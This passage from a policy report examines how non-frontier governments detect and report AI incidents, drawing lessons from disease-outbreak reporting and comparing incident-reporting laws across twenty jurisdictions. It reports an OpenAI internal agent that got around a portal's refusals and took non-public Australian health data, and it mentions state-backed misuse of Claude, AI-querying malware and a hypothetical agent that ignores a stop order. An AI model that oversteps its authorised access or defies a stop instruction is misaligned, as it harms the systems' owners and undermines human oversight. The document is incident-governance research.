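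If countries report late because they are unable to report sooner, delays should be longest where clinics and laboratories are weakest. If unwillingness also matters, delays should differ between countries with similar surveillance but different amounts to lose from reporting. This comparison depends on how well researchers can measure both surveillance and potential losses. Weak surveillance and large potential losses also often occur together, since a country with weak laboratories may depend heavily on tourism or a few exports. A dataset of delays also leaves out outbreaks that were never reported, which include the most successful concealments and the worst failures of detection.

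Much of the delay in the poorest places comes from an inability to detect outbreaks. *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010* gives a median of 29 days between the start of an outbreak and its detection, based on 16 outbreaks, one of which took 80 days to detect. Rewards for reporting could have shortened that period only by persuading governments to look harder. After detection, a further 23 days typically passed before confirmation and 30 before an official declaration. Those delays could reflect slow laboratories, reluctance, or both. Delays in WHO's verification are ambiguous in the same way, because it generally requires both laboratory confirmation and the consent of the national authorities, according to *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*.

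One way to measure reporting delay is to start from when somebody outside the government already knows of the outbreak. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks associated with country transparency?* uses the time between a report on ProMED-mail, a non-profit alert network, and one from WHO. The gap varied with a country's civil liberties and human development. This suggests that politics matters even when an outbreak is no longer secret, but the study lacked data on communications infrastructure, which could explain both associations. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* links shorter delays to media freedom and internet access. A free press helps a government learn about an outbreak and also makes it harder to hide one, so either effect could explain the association.

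Practitioners also describe an unwillingness to report. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) surveyed 56 field epidemiologists. Of these, 20 said that fear of economic damage had a high impact on reporting, 23 said the same of media exposure, and 23 complained that governments took little interest. Most respondents in middle-income countries thought economic fears had at least some effect, while most in high-income countries thought they had none. The survey is small and records opinions, but some of the written answers describe a mechanism missing from the statistical studies. Local governments that fear losing tourists sometimes stop a notification before it reaches the capital, especially in federal systems. A reward paid to the national government may therefore do little to motivate the provincial official who has the information.

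### Publishing without a government's consent

Besides penalties and rewards, the risk of exposure may affect whether states report outbreaks. Ge tested her model's prediction that isolated states would report more once the 2005 reform let WHO publish information about outbreaks without their consent.

She counted items in Disease Outbreak News, WHO's public bulletin, which includes only outbreaks that the country concerned has confirmed. Her difference-in-differences design compares how the count changed after the reform in states with close ties to the United States and in states with weaker ties. Before the reform, states that were politically distant from the United States had fewer items, and afterwards the gap narrowed. The effect appears only for distance from the United States and its allies, not for distance from China or Russia.

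In an earlier draft from 2022, Ge replaced the bulletin count with the number of outbreak events and the pattern disappeared, which suggests that the distant states had been reporting less and not simply having fewer outbreaks. She found no similar pattern for economic or geographic links, which fits poorly with her model because it relies partly on economic ties. Political alignment seems to explain most of the pattern, perhaps because governments treat friendly states more gently for reasons unrelated to trade.

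The reform made several changes at once, which limits what the result can show. It extended the regulations from a short list of diseases to any health risk of urgent international concern, obliged states to maintain surveillance, and allowed WHO's director-general to declare an international emergency. Any of these could have affected isolated states more. The check on outbreak events also helps only if the count of events does not itself depend on surveillance. A bulletin item shows that a government confirmed an outbreak, but not whether it volunteered the news or confirmed it under pressure after WHO already knew. Either kind of report would be useful to other countries, but only a volunteered one gives them an early start.

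### Travel bans after South Africa's warning

South Africa told WHO on 24 November 2021 about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, which its scientists had found by sequencing samples. WHO named the variant Omicron two days later. By then Britain had suspended flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours. The United States announced a travel ban on eight countries in southern Africa, several of which had reported no cases of the variant. WHO advised against blanket bans. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at detecting variants.

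The bans did little to keep Omicron out. Dutch health authorities later found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported it. By the time the United States lifted its ban at the end of December, Omicron was spreading fast there. Southern African countries nonetheless lost visitors at the start of their summer season.

Such reactions were common long before 2021. In the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, 47 states imposed trade or travel barriers against WHO's recommendation. Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, argues that governments use barriers to avoid losing support at home. Lencucha and Bandara (2021), in *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*, report that over 30% of governments went against WHO's travel recommendations in the West African Ebola epidemic. They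 add that countries with no outbreak also suffer losses. Kenya, far from the epidemic, lost visitors who feared catching Ebola. A country that depends on tourism may therefore press its neighbours to play down their reports.

Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues (2022), in *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision*, found that information from WHO could itself trigger the border restrictions that the International Health Regulations are meant to limit. *International border restrictions during COVID-19 as global health security theatre* argues that such restrictions often provide little public health benefit and can encourage governments to conceal outbreaks to avoid being targeted by them.

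Omicron is weaker evidence than it first appears that the prospect of penalties deters governments from reporting. South Africa reported the variant promptly, so the episode shows that a government can suffer for giving a warning, but not that fear of penalties kept one from doing so. Concealment would also have been difficult, because laboratories in several countries were sequencing the virus and one of them would probably have found the variant within days. A country with fewer laboratories and less scientific contact abroad would have had more reason to stay quiet. The travel bans gave such countries a clear example of what could follow a report, but nobody can observe how many governments drew that lesson.

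Lencucha and Bandara therefore say that withholding information is sometimes a rational response to real risks. They propose a dedicated fund for countries that follow the reporting rules and suffer most from restrictions. Such a fund would lower *r*, but mistrust would remain a problem. They give the example of Indonesia, which stopped sharing bird flu samples after it learned that drug companies were patenting modified strains. The later negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing are more about that grievance than about the speed of warnings.

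### Which findings could apply to AI

The finding most likely to apply to AI incidents is that governments report more or less as the consequences of reporting change, since this does not depend on biology. The size of the effect, five or six points a year, does not transfer because it comes from one disease, one vaccine and one pilgrimage.

If Laxminarayan and colleagues are right about credibility, the countries that changed how they reported meningitis were those that could plausibly claim to have no cases. Almost every non-frontier state could plausibly claim to have had no AI incidents, since other governments have little basis for expecting one in Chile rather than Kenya. Rewards and penalties might therefore have more effect on AI reports than they had on reports in the meningitis belt. This is speculative, because the credibility explanation is one of the less certain parts of the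 study.

Travel bans also cast doubt on whether chip suppliers would keep a promise not to retaliate, even if doing so would barely reduce their safety. WHO had advised that many travel bans had little value, but governments imposed them anyway because doing something was popular at home. A president facing angry voters after an attack that began abroad might restrict chip sales for the same reason.

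Other results depend on features of disease that AI incidents lack, such as visible patients. People with meningitis come to clinics, and a laboratory can identify the bacterium, so when a country that usually has cases stops reporting them, it is reasonable to suspect concealment. A country that reports no AI incidents may not have noticed any, so a reward of the same value could produce far fewer additional reports for AI than for meningitis.

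The vaccine was also unusually well suited to rewarding reports. It was scarce, so the group had to decide where to send it, and the case numbers a government submitted to qualify served as its report. It was most useful to a country with an epidemic, so governments had little reason to invent one. It also reduced the harm at home, so it was both a conditional benefit and outside help. Assistance with stopping an AI incident has some of these properties, but computing power has few of them, because a government would want it even if nothing had gone wrong.

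The scheme also built on a long-established notification system. According to *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening*, the first international sanitary conference met in 1851 to coordinate action on cholera, and the regime that followed rested on two principles, prompt notification by states and limits on health measures that harm trade. By 1996, African health ministries had been sending case numbers to WHO for decades. The group only had to attach a reward to an existing channel that had an agreed unit to count. For AI, governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident and whom to tell before any reward could work.

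Laxminarayan and colleagues could also use that history to test whether the reward worked, by comparing reporting after 1996 with reporting in earlier years and with reporting of measles. An AI scheme would start with no such record. If reports rose after it began, its sponsors could not easily tell whether governments had become more willing to report incidents or whether incidents had become more common.

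## What a government can detect

To warn other states about an AI incident, a government has to know that harm has occurred, or nearly occurred, and that an AI system helped to cause it. Different people usually know these two things. For example, hospital staff can see that their computers have failed, while the company that runs the model, perhaps on another continent, can see what somebody asked it to do. Gomez and colleagues describe three layers, with the available data at the bottom, the definition of an incident in the middle, and rules for escalating incidents at the top. An escalation rule cannot work if it relies on data nobody holds.

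### Who holds the evidence

The table shows where to find evidence of each kind of incident. It divides fine-tuning and open-weight incidents by where the model runs, because the location determines whether anyone besides the user has a record.

| Kind of incident | Who holds a record of what the model did | Who sees the harm | What would reveal that AI was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider, usually abroad | Victims and the agencies they tell | The provider's logs, matched with the time and place of the harm |
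| Model fine-tuned through a provider's service | The provider, and perhaps the firm that ordered the training | The firm's customers | The provider's logs, and a comparison of the model before and after training |
| Model fine-tuned and run by a domestic firm | The firm, if it keeps logs | The firm's customers or the public | The firm's logs and its altered model |
| Open-weight model reached through a hosting company | The hosting company | Victims and the agencies they tell | The host's records, or software on the victim's computer that contacts the model |
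| Open-weight model on the user's own computers | Only the user, if anyone | Victims and the agencies they tell | Seized equipment, a witness, or traces in the attack itself |

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can keep a copy of the request, the answer and the account details. Somebody who runs an open-weight model on their own computers sends the developer nothing. The repository that supplied the file may know who downloaded it, but a popular model has many downloaders, and any of them can pass on a copy. If the user rents computers, the cloud company knows who paid and how much computing power they used, but usually little about what they used it for.

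The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide from July 2025, recognised that developers can hardly monitor misuse of a model after an open release. According to Özcan and colleagues, they encourage developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to those who build on the model. These steps may prevent some incidents, but they don't help a government detect them. Investigators can use the provider's logs to look for a suspect if the model is hosted, but they have to find the suspect first if an open-weight model was run locally.

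When a domestic firm fine-tunes a model and runs it itself, detection is easiest in one respect, because the evidence is within the government's legal reach. Investigators could send the same requests to the original and fine-tuned models to see whether the firm's training changed the answers. But the firm has little reason to volunteer its logs, and if it weakened the safeguards by accident, it may not know it has anything to disclose.

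### Harm without an identified cause

People can notice harm without noticing that AI was involved, because a model's output often resembles a person's work. A server log may not show whether a person or an agent composed a request. A fraud victim cannot tell who or what wrote a convincing message.

Gomez and colleagues first ask whether AI was a causal factor, and let the assessor state how confident they are in the answer. Their scheme worked reliably for incidents that were sudden and individually severe, and that had a chain of events in which the assessor could identify AI's part. It worked less well for harm that builds up from many small interactions. For a single conversation or fake image, nobody can say whether the harm would have happened without the AI.

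Existing monitoring systems don't establish what causes incidents. Business Standard (2026) reported that Marko Grobelnik, Slovenia's digital champion at the European Commission, said of current incident monitoring that "we don't have any notion of causality" at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. At the same event, an official from Brazil's science ministry said that his country had recently suffered an "unprecedented attack" on its systems, but the article gives no cause. A government in that position knows it has been attacked, but could not report that AI was involved until investigators established what the attackers used.

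Even after someone has identified AI as a cause, the news still has to reach officials who could warn other states. The chance of detection used earlier therefore has three parts:

*chance of detection = chance that someone notices the harm × chance that someone identifies AI as a cause × chance that the news reaches the right officials*

Each chance assumes that the previous step succeeded. Invented chances of 70%, 40% and 70% would produce the earlier example of a country that detects a fifth of its incidents. If victims noticed every incident, detection would rise only to 28%. If investigators instead became twice as likely to identify AI, it would rise to 39%. A warning from the provider covers the first two steps, so only the last step's 70% chance would remain for the incidents it discloses.

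### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where the agency Services Australia publishes figures on the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and somebody had asked it to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare website.

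An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government health portal that, according to Defence Minister Richard Marles, contained only aggregate figures on healthcare use, with no individual claims or medical histories (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). The incident involved a hosted model, but nobody in Australia was using it. The agent was running inside OpenAI during what the company called "internal training and evaluation" (OpenAI, *How we will do better for Australia*, 2026).

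OpenAI had the record from the start but did not know what was in it. It found the breach by reviewing billions of earlier runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* reports that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, later said the review involved sifting 50 petabytes of data, with AI flagging material for people to examine.

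| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had documented it | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | 54 |
| Until OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Until the prime minister's office and national cyber and AI safety officials knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| Until the government told the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

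For the first 83 of these 97 days the Australian government had nothing to report, so no reward could have drawn a warning from it before 10 September. The remaining fourteen days were within its control, and the documents show how slowly information can move even in a well-staffed administration. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia's address for public tip-offs, and nobody read the email until a routine check of the inbox almost 36 hours later. A weekend passed before staff began to test whether the weakness was real, and they confirmed it on 15 September. Services Australia told the cyber security centre of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute were among those who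 learned of it only on the ninth day.

Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. The chance of exposure was high because a foreign company already knew everything about the breach. Australia's prompt disclosure after 19 September is therefore weak evidence of what a government would do if it alone knew of an incident.

#### Why the government missed it

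Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had refused the agent's requests and the agent had found a way around the refusals. So some defences worked, but apparently nobody recognised the attempts as an intrusion. He promised an inquiry to examine why government systems had failed to detect it. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of the resulting review, including one to consider making AI firms report such incidents. It did not publish the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post relaying the Guardian's account, so the official explanation for the missed intrusion remains private.

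In 2024 the national audit office judged that Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents were only "partly effective" and that the agency was poorly placed to recover from a major breach (GovTech Review, *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident*, 2024). Services Australia agreed to ten recommendations. The audit focused more on managing incidents than on detecting them, and it came two years before the breach, so it can't show that these weaknesses caused the agency to miss the agent.

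The government also depended on OpenAI's account of what had happened. The company's first email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* shows that by the end of September the company was listing credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Further investigation may explain the change. Services Australia could examine its own server, and OpenAI had offered supporting evidence, but the record of the agent's actions was in California. If Australia had immediately passed the first account on to other governments, its warning would have been wrong about credentials, which mattered to anyone checking a similar system.

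### Singapore's request to AI firms

After the Australian case, Singapore turned directly to the AI companies. Its Coordinating Minister for National Security, K. Shanmugam, said on 13 October that it was among the governments that had asked the leading companies to share what they knew of an incident without delay, so that officials could follow events as they happened, according to The Straits Times. Two days later, Lehane promised that OpenAI would alert affected agencies and organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred. He gave no deadline and said the company was waiting to see whether the government would set one.

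The promise leaves much to the firm's discretion. In the Australian case, at least 29 days passed between OpenAI documenting the breach and the email to Services Australia, and Lehane conceded that the company should have been much quicker. A firm that wants to be confident before it reports can always investigate longer. Lehane pointed out that governments also disagree about timing, since some want a thorough analysis and others want to hear as soon as the company knows anything. Early warnings are more useful for closing a weakness, but more of them will be false alarms.

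The alert may also go to a company or hospital instead of the government. Lehane described contacting the affected entity, and OpenAI lets affected organisations decide whether it names them in public. If a private firm in Singapore receives such an alert and does not disclose it, the government may learn nothing unless a rule requires the firm to report it. Other states would lose more, because they would see only OpenAI's general description of what it found.

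Singapore is also better placed than most non-frontier states to make such a request. OpenAI has committed $300 million there. Anthropic opened an office in the city in October and has signed an agreement with the government that covers incident response. A poorer country could ask for the same treatment, but it has less to offer a company in return.

### Detection by a provider

A provider that monitors how its model is used can detect misuse and respond to it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it labelled GTG-1002, which it believed the Chinese state was sponsoring, had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations worldwide and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Over roughly ten days it closed accounts, notified affected organisations and contacted authorities.

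A victim might have found intruders in its network on its own, but it would have had much more trouble discovering that an AI model had done a large part of the work. No single victim could have seen that the same operators were attacking organisations in other countries. Anthropic could see both because all the requests to the model went through its servers. Outsiders have to rely largely on the company to learn how much of the attack the model carried out.

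If Anthropic was right about who was behind the campaign, the government of the country where the attack began had ordered or approved it, and no offer of help would have persuaded that government to warn the victims. The victims' governments might have reported it, but they would have been passing on what a private company had told them.

A non-frontier state can still learn a lot from provider reports of this kind. In a submission to the Australian government in August 2025, the charity Good Ancestors (2025) used another Anthropic report to show how criminals were using AI. That report covered a large extortion operation, a North Korean employment fraud and the sale of AI-generated ransomware by someone with only basic coding skills. However, Anthropic chose which cases to publish and could only describe misuse of its own models. A government that relied on providers would learn most about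 the models whose developers search most thoroughly for misuse, and almost nothing about open-weight models run on private computers.

### Detection by a national team

Ukraine is the best example of a non-frontier state that detected an AI-related attack by itself and reported it publicly. In July 2025, CERT-UA, its national computer emergency response team, published an alert about malware it called LAMEHUG, which attackers had emailed to Ukrainian government bodies. The malware sent requests to Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and acted on the answers. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments connect to Russian military intelligence.

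AI's part in this attack was easier to identify than it will often be, for two reasons. First, the program depended on the model while running, so analysts who obtained a copy could see that it was designed to contact one. If the attackers had only used a model beforehand to help write ordinary malware, the finished program might have shown no sign of it. Second, the program reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, so the requests went through a company that could in principle keep records or refuse access. Although LAMEHUG used an open-weight model, it was not the hardest case in the table, which is a model running on the attacker's own computers.

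Ukraine's willingness to publish is also unusual. It was at war with Russia, and exposing a Russian attack brought it sympathy and help, so it probably lost little by reporting and may have come out ahead. The alert therefore shows that a government outside the frontier can detect such an incident, but it is little evidence of whether one would publish when a warning might scare away investors or annoy a supplier. Ukraine's ability to detect attacks is also unusual, because years of Russian cyberattacks have given its specialists more practice than most countries' teams have.

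### Capacity in richer and poorer states

Counting institutions is a poor way to compare how much countries can detect. Good Ancestors argued in 2025 that the lack of an AI safety institute limited Australia's understanding of how AI affects cybersecurity, even though the country worked with Britain's institute through an international network. A year later Australia had its own institute, as well as experience of several very large data breaches since 2022. But neither the institute, the signals intelligence agency, the national cyber coordinator nor the 24-hour operations centre at Services Australia noticed the agent.

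An AI safety institute mainly tests models and advises officials. It can explain how an agent might behave, and it could help investigators decide whether a set of traces looks like an agent's work, but it does not monitor a health agency's servers. In figures published by ANAO, the Australian audit office, 82% of departments and similar central government bodies assessed themselves as having an incident response plan. Having such a plan doesn't guarantee much, because it covers what to do once someone has noticed a problem.

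Poorer countries presumably do worse, and disease surveillance gives a rough idea of how much worse. In the fragile states described earlier, outbreaks typically went unnoticed for about a month, even though nurses can see the patients. A breach like the Australian one leaves no visible victims. To confirm its cause, a government needs people who can analyse software and a foreign company's records, and who are probably harder to find in a low-income country than laboratory staff.

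A government's record of past incidents also cannot show how much it detects. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that determine how many incidents appear in a database: how often harm occurs per use, how much people use the systems, and how likely someone is to observe and report the harm. A country with five recorded incidents could have had ten or a hundred. When a type of harm has no recorded cases, Abraham and colleagues call this "absence of evidence" and warn against reading it as safety.

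Abraham and colleagues use self-driving cars, which journalists follow closely, to show the difficulty. The AI Incident Database contained 75 incidents involving these cars between July 2014 and February 2025. Incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported, and 57% of the months had none. Abraham and colleagues could check these records against better data only because California makes companies report every collision in their test programmes and the miles they drive. No such data exist for most uses of AI or for most countries. The database also depends on press coverage, so it probably misses more incidents in countries with fewer technology journalists. A low count for a poor country may therefore reflect limited press coverage as much as the safety of its AI systems.

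### Aid for detection

Other states could pay to improve detection, as donors have done for disease surveillance. Australia already funds similar work on cybersecurity in the Pacific. Its 2023 plan included more than $26 million for cyber assistance teams there and a further $17 million partly to identify vulnerabilities in the region, according to AAP's *nearly 600m to strengthen cyber defences in new plan*. Such teams could find an intrusion, but identifying an AI agent behind it would take more skills and often a provider's cooperation.

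The most useful aid depends on the incident. For hosted models, the cheapest improvement may be a contact point that providers know about and that is staffed every day, since OpenAI's warning went unread for a day and a half. A small state could share one with its neighbours. For a model that a domestic firm has altered, the government mainly needs the legal power to demand logs and somebody who can read them. Incidents with local open-weight models need the most expensive help, such as forensic laboratories and specialists who can compare malware from several countries.

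Whether any of this would lead to more warnings depends on what governments do with the additional knowledge. The country in the earlier example detected four of its 20 incidents a year, reported two and kept two secret. If aid raises detection from 20% to 60% and the country still reports half of the incidents it detects, it reports six a year and conceals six, three times as many of each. The aid would reduce the number of reports only if the country reported less than 17% of the incidents it detected.

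A fall that large seems unlikely, although better detection can make reporting less attractive in the model discussed earlier. A more realistic worry is that the newly discovered incidents would be easier to conceal than the old ones. A government probably already knows about the spectacular cases, where victims complain and the press asks questions. Better tools would add near misses, quiet intrusions and cases in which a state agency was at fault. If the country reported only a fifth of the eight additional incidents, it would send 3.6 reports a year instead of six. A reward that raised willingness to 90% would produce the same number without any aid. The two measures work best together, because with detection at 60% and willingness at 90% for all incidents, the country would send 10.8 reports a year.

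If a government does not tell other states about an incident, it can still help them by telling the provider of a hosted model, which may then look for the same behaviour elsewhere. But those states will not know to check their own systems. A local open-weight model has no provider to tell, so the knowledge benefits only the government's own country.

Donors could make concealment harder by sending people as well as equipment. A foreign specialist who helps to examine a server will know what was on it. This raises the chance of exposure if the host government stays silent, and so lowers the reward it would need to report the incident. But a ministry that fears exposure may refuse foreign teams, keep them away from sensitive systems or insist on confidentiality, and a donor that breaks a confidentiality agreement will get less access next time. Sending only equipment avoids these fears, but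 the donor then doesn't learn what the government finds.

The part of a government that receives the aid may also matter. Intelligence agencies often have the strongest technical skills, but they habitually keep what they learn secret. CERT-UA, a civilian response team, routinely publishes alerts that other countries' defenders read. Funding a team like this might therefore produce more warnings than giving the same money to an intelligence service, even if the intelligence service would find more incidents.

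## Rules that oblige firms to tell the government

A government that cannot find AI incidents itself can require the firms that see them to report to it. These domestic reports cost the state much less than a forensic laboratory. The firm running the model may also hold the logs, so its report can show that an AI system caused the harm, which is what officials find hardest to establish.

Schwab and colleagues test a duty to report for four parts: a body that receives the report, an event that triggers the duty, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has all four, since a firm that suffers a breach of personal data must tell a named authority within 72 hours or risk a fine. Without a named recipient, a firm does not know whom to tell. It can argue that an event did not count if the trigger is vague, delay indefinitely if there is no deadline,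 and stay silent without losing anything if there is no consequence.

### What twenty jurisdictions require

Schwab and colleagues applied this test to nineteen national jurisdictions and the European Union. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched laws, official guidance, strategies and bills for provisions aimed at general-purpose AI or its particular risks. They counted a reporting duty only if its trigger included serious harm, such as a death, a grave violation of rights or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If a completed search found nothing, they recorded that as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

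The search produced 105 records on incident reporting. Of these, 27 were operative provisions that require or recommend some form of reporting, and 78 were confirmed absences of such provisions. One jurisdiction can account for several absences. Ten jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own. France and Germany relied on EU law, while Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates had no such duty at all.

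Some countries with few or no provisions on reporting were active in the study's other areas. The United Arab Emirates had no reporting provisions but 32 in areas such as evaluation and prohibitions. Australia and the United Kingdom each had more than 40 provisions in total, but only two on reporting.

The 27 provisions are also mostly incomplete. Nineteen state no consequence for failing to report, and only three state both a time limit and a consequence. Nine apply to the providers that build or supply the AI, but only three of those are binding and in force, all under EU law. On 30 July, no provider in the rest of the sample had a binding duty to report serious AI incidents.

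A Canadian hospital would still have to report some AI incidents under general laws on data breaches or cyberattacks. The study excludes such laws if they do not single out general-purpose AI, and it also excludes duties that cover only near misses. It records what texts require, which can differ from what firms do. Japan, for example, has no binding AI law of this kind, but an expert told the team that Japanese firms treat a ministry's guidance as an instruction.

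The study could also make the picture look better than it is. The paper is a working draft, the team chose the jurisdictions deliberately, and none is a low-income country. States with fewer lawyers and regulators probably have even fewer rules. The results for Korea and Israel depend partly on machine-assisted translation, although experts reviewed them. The definitions come partly from the EU AI Act, which helps explain why the EU's rules appear the most complete.

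The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by researchers at Chinese institutions, similarly found that only six of 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It used public information up to 31 August. Its sample also includes few poorer countries, with only three classed as lower-middle-income or low-income.

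### Rules in the EU, India, Korea and Brazil

The table applies the four-part test to seven rules. The entries for India, Korea and Brazil show the position on 30 July 2026.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Period | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems to national authorities | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Fines |
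| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Fines |
| India, cyber guidelines | Organisations to CERT-In, the national computer emergency team | Cyber incident, including AI-assisted attacks | 6 hours | None stated |
| India, 2026 rules for online intermediaries | Platforms to the appropriate authority | Material involving an offence that another law says must be reported | None | Loss of legal protection for users' content |
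| Korea, financial-sector guidelines | Financial companies to their supervisor | AI incident that could become systemic, or a concern that one may occur | "Immediately" | None |
| Brazil, 2025 judicial resolution | Courts to another public body | Adverse event involving generative AI | 72 hours | Corrective action |
| Brazil, AI bill | Providers and others to public authorities | Serious incident | Left to sectoral authorities | Corrective order |

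#### The European Union

Under Article 73, a firm has up to 15 days to report an ordinary case, ten after a death, and two if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption. By comparison, OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about a breach it had already documented. Article 73 might not have applied to that case even in Europe, because the agent was internal and the article covers high-risk systems.

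The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may have little practical effect for some time. As *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and border control, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the amendments, a company that builds a system on its own general-purpose model now reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority, with the same deadlines and fines.

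Article 55 matters more for the largest models. It sets no fixed reporting deadline, but a voluntary code sets staged deadlines for firms that sign it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, after the mapping closed. On 29 August it sent model providers its first binding requests for information, including some on safety and on monitoring models in use (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). A regulator that can demand records can more easily discover that a firm failed to report.

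Lawyers still disagree about what the Act covers. OpenAI has filed a serious incident report, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Disagreement over such a prominent case gives firms with smaller incidents room to decide that they need not report them.

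#### India, Korea and Brazil

India has five reporting provisions, more than any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but none is addressed to model providers. The shortest deadline is six hours, under cybersecurity rules that CERT-In has extended by adding AI-assisted attacks to the list of reportable events. The rule for online intermediaries is the only one that is both binding and specific to AI, and it sets no reporting deadline.

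Korea's 2025 Framework Act puts binding duties on AI businesses but creates no channel for reporting incidents. The only reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, so hospitals and power companies have no comparable place to report. Financial firms may follow the guidelines anyway, because the supervisor that wrote them also oversees those firms in other matters.

When the mapping closed, Korea was consulting on a draft notification for operators of very large models, and the draft might fill part of this gap. The Act's computing threshold is 10^26 operations, the figure Schwab and colleagues use to identify frontier developers. No Korean developer had reached it, so the draft would mainly affect foreign developers or Korean firms that deploy their models. The draft would not cover small fine-tuned models.

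Brazil's general AI bill contains two reporting provisions for providers, which would be unusual outside the EU. But the bill has been before the legislature for more than three years, and its Article 42 leaves the reporting deadline to sectoral authorities. Brazil's only complete reporting rule applies to its courts. It gives the judiciary a record of its own failures but does not require outside firms to report anything.

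A country that cannot penalise a foreign provider might rely on the EU's powers instead. Schwab and colleagues suggest that it could keep its own incident database and share it with the AI Office, which can demand information from providers, evaluate models and restrict their sale. The country would gain influence over firms that might otherwise ignore it, but it would depend on the AI Office's priorities and on the office having enough staff to act.

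### Triggers written for other problems

Eight of the 27 provisions use channels that governments built for cyberattacks, data breaches, financial crime or harmful online content. Reusing a channel is quick and cheap because officials already know the firms and the firms know whom to call. The drawback is that the channel's original reporting trigger usually still applies.

A data-breach law, for instance, applies when someone exposes personal data. The Australian portal held only aggregate healthcare figures, so stealing them would probably not have triggered such a law. A cyber-incident rule fits an intrusion better, but these rules generally bind the organisation under attack, and the portal's operator had not noticed the intrusion. Neither kind of rule would necessarily apply if a company's agent ignored an instruction to stop and an engineer cut its power before it did any damage. Other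 states might want to know about that event more than about a routine data leak.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, found that India's telecoms, cybersecurity and data protection laws do not require operators to report AI failures that involve no intruder or leaked data, even if many customers lose service. For example, telephone networks use AI to manage traffic and filter spam, and a model may gradually become less accurate as conditions change, or a filter may block legitimate messages. Agarwal and Nene propose adding serious AI failures to the existing telecoms rules and naming one government body to collect the reports.

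Even when a cyber rule applies, the report may not mention AI. Within six hours, a firm can tell that a server is behaving strangely but can rarely establish what attacked it. In the earlier example of a country that detects about a fifth of its incidents, a cyber rule that brought every identified case to the right officials would raise detection only to 28%. Requiring firms to update the first report once the cause is known would help more, if someone could find the cause.

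Governments can adapt an existing reporting requirement to cover AI instead of replacing it. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells financial bodies to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises suspicion. The reports go through an established channel, and officials can pick out the AI cases afterwards.

Purpose-built AI rules have weak triggers too. Gomez and colleagues note that the EU Act and California's Senate Bill 53 generally wait for confirmed harm. Under the Californian law, the theft of a model's weights must be reported only if it results in death, injury or property damage, and the developer may never learn of that harm. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the European Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on Article 73 assumes one system and one event. They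 argue that the espionage campaign Anthropic detected would not clearly have been reportable under the draft, because the attackers split it into many harmless-looking tasks.

Some researchers want firms to report every incident and near miss, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that this could burden both the firms and the officials who have to read the reports. A small ministry may find a few detailed reports more useful than hundreds it has no time to read.

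### Reports without penalties

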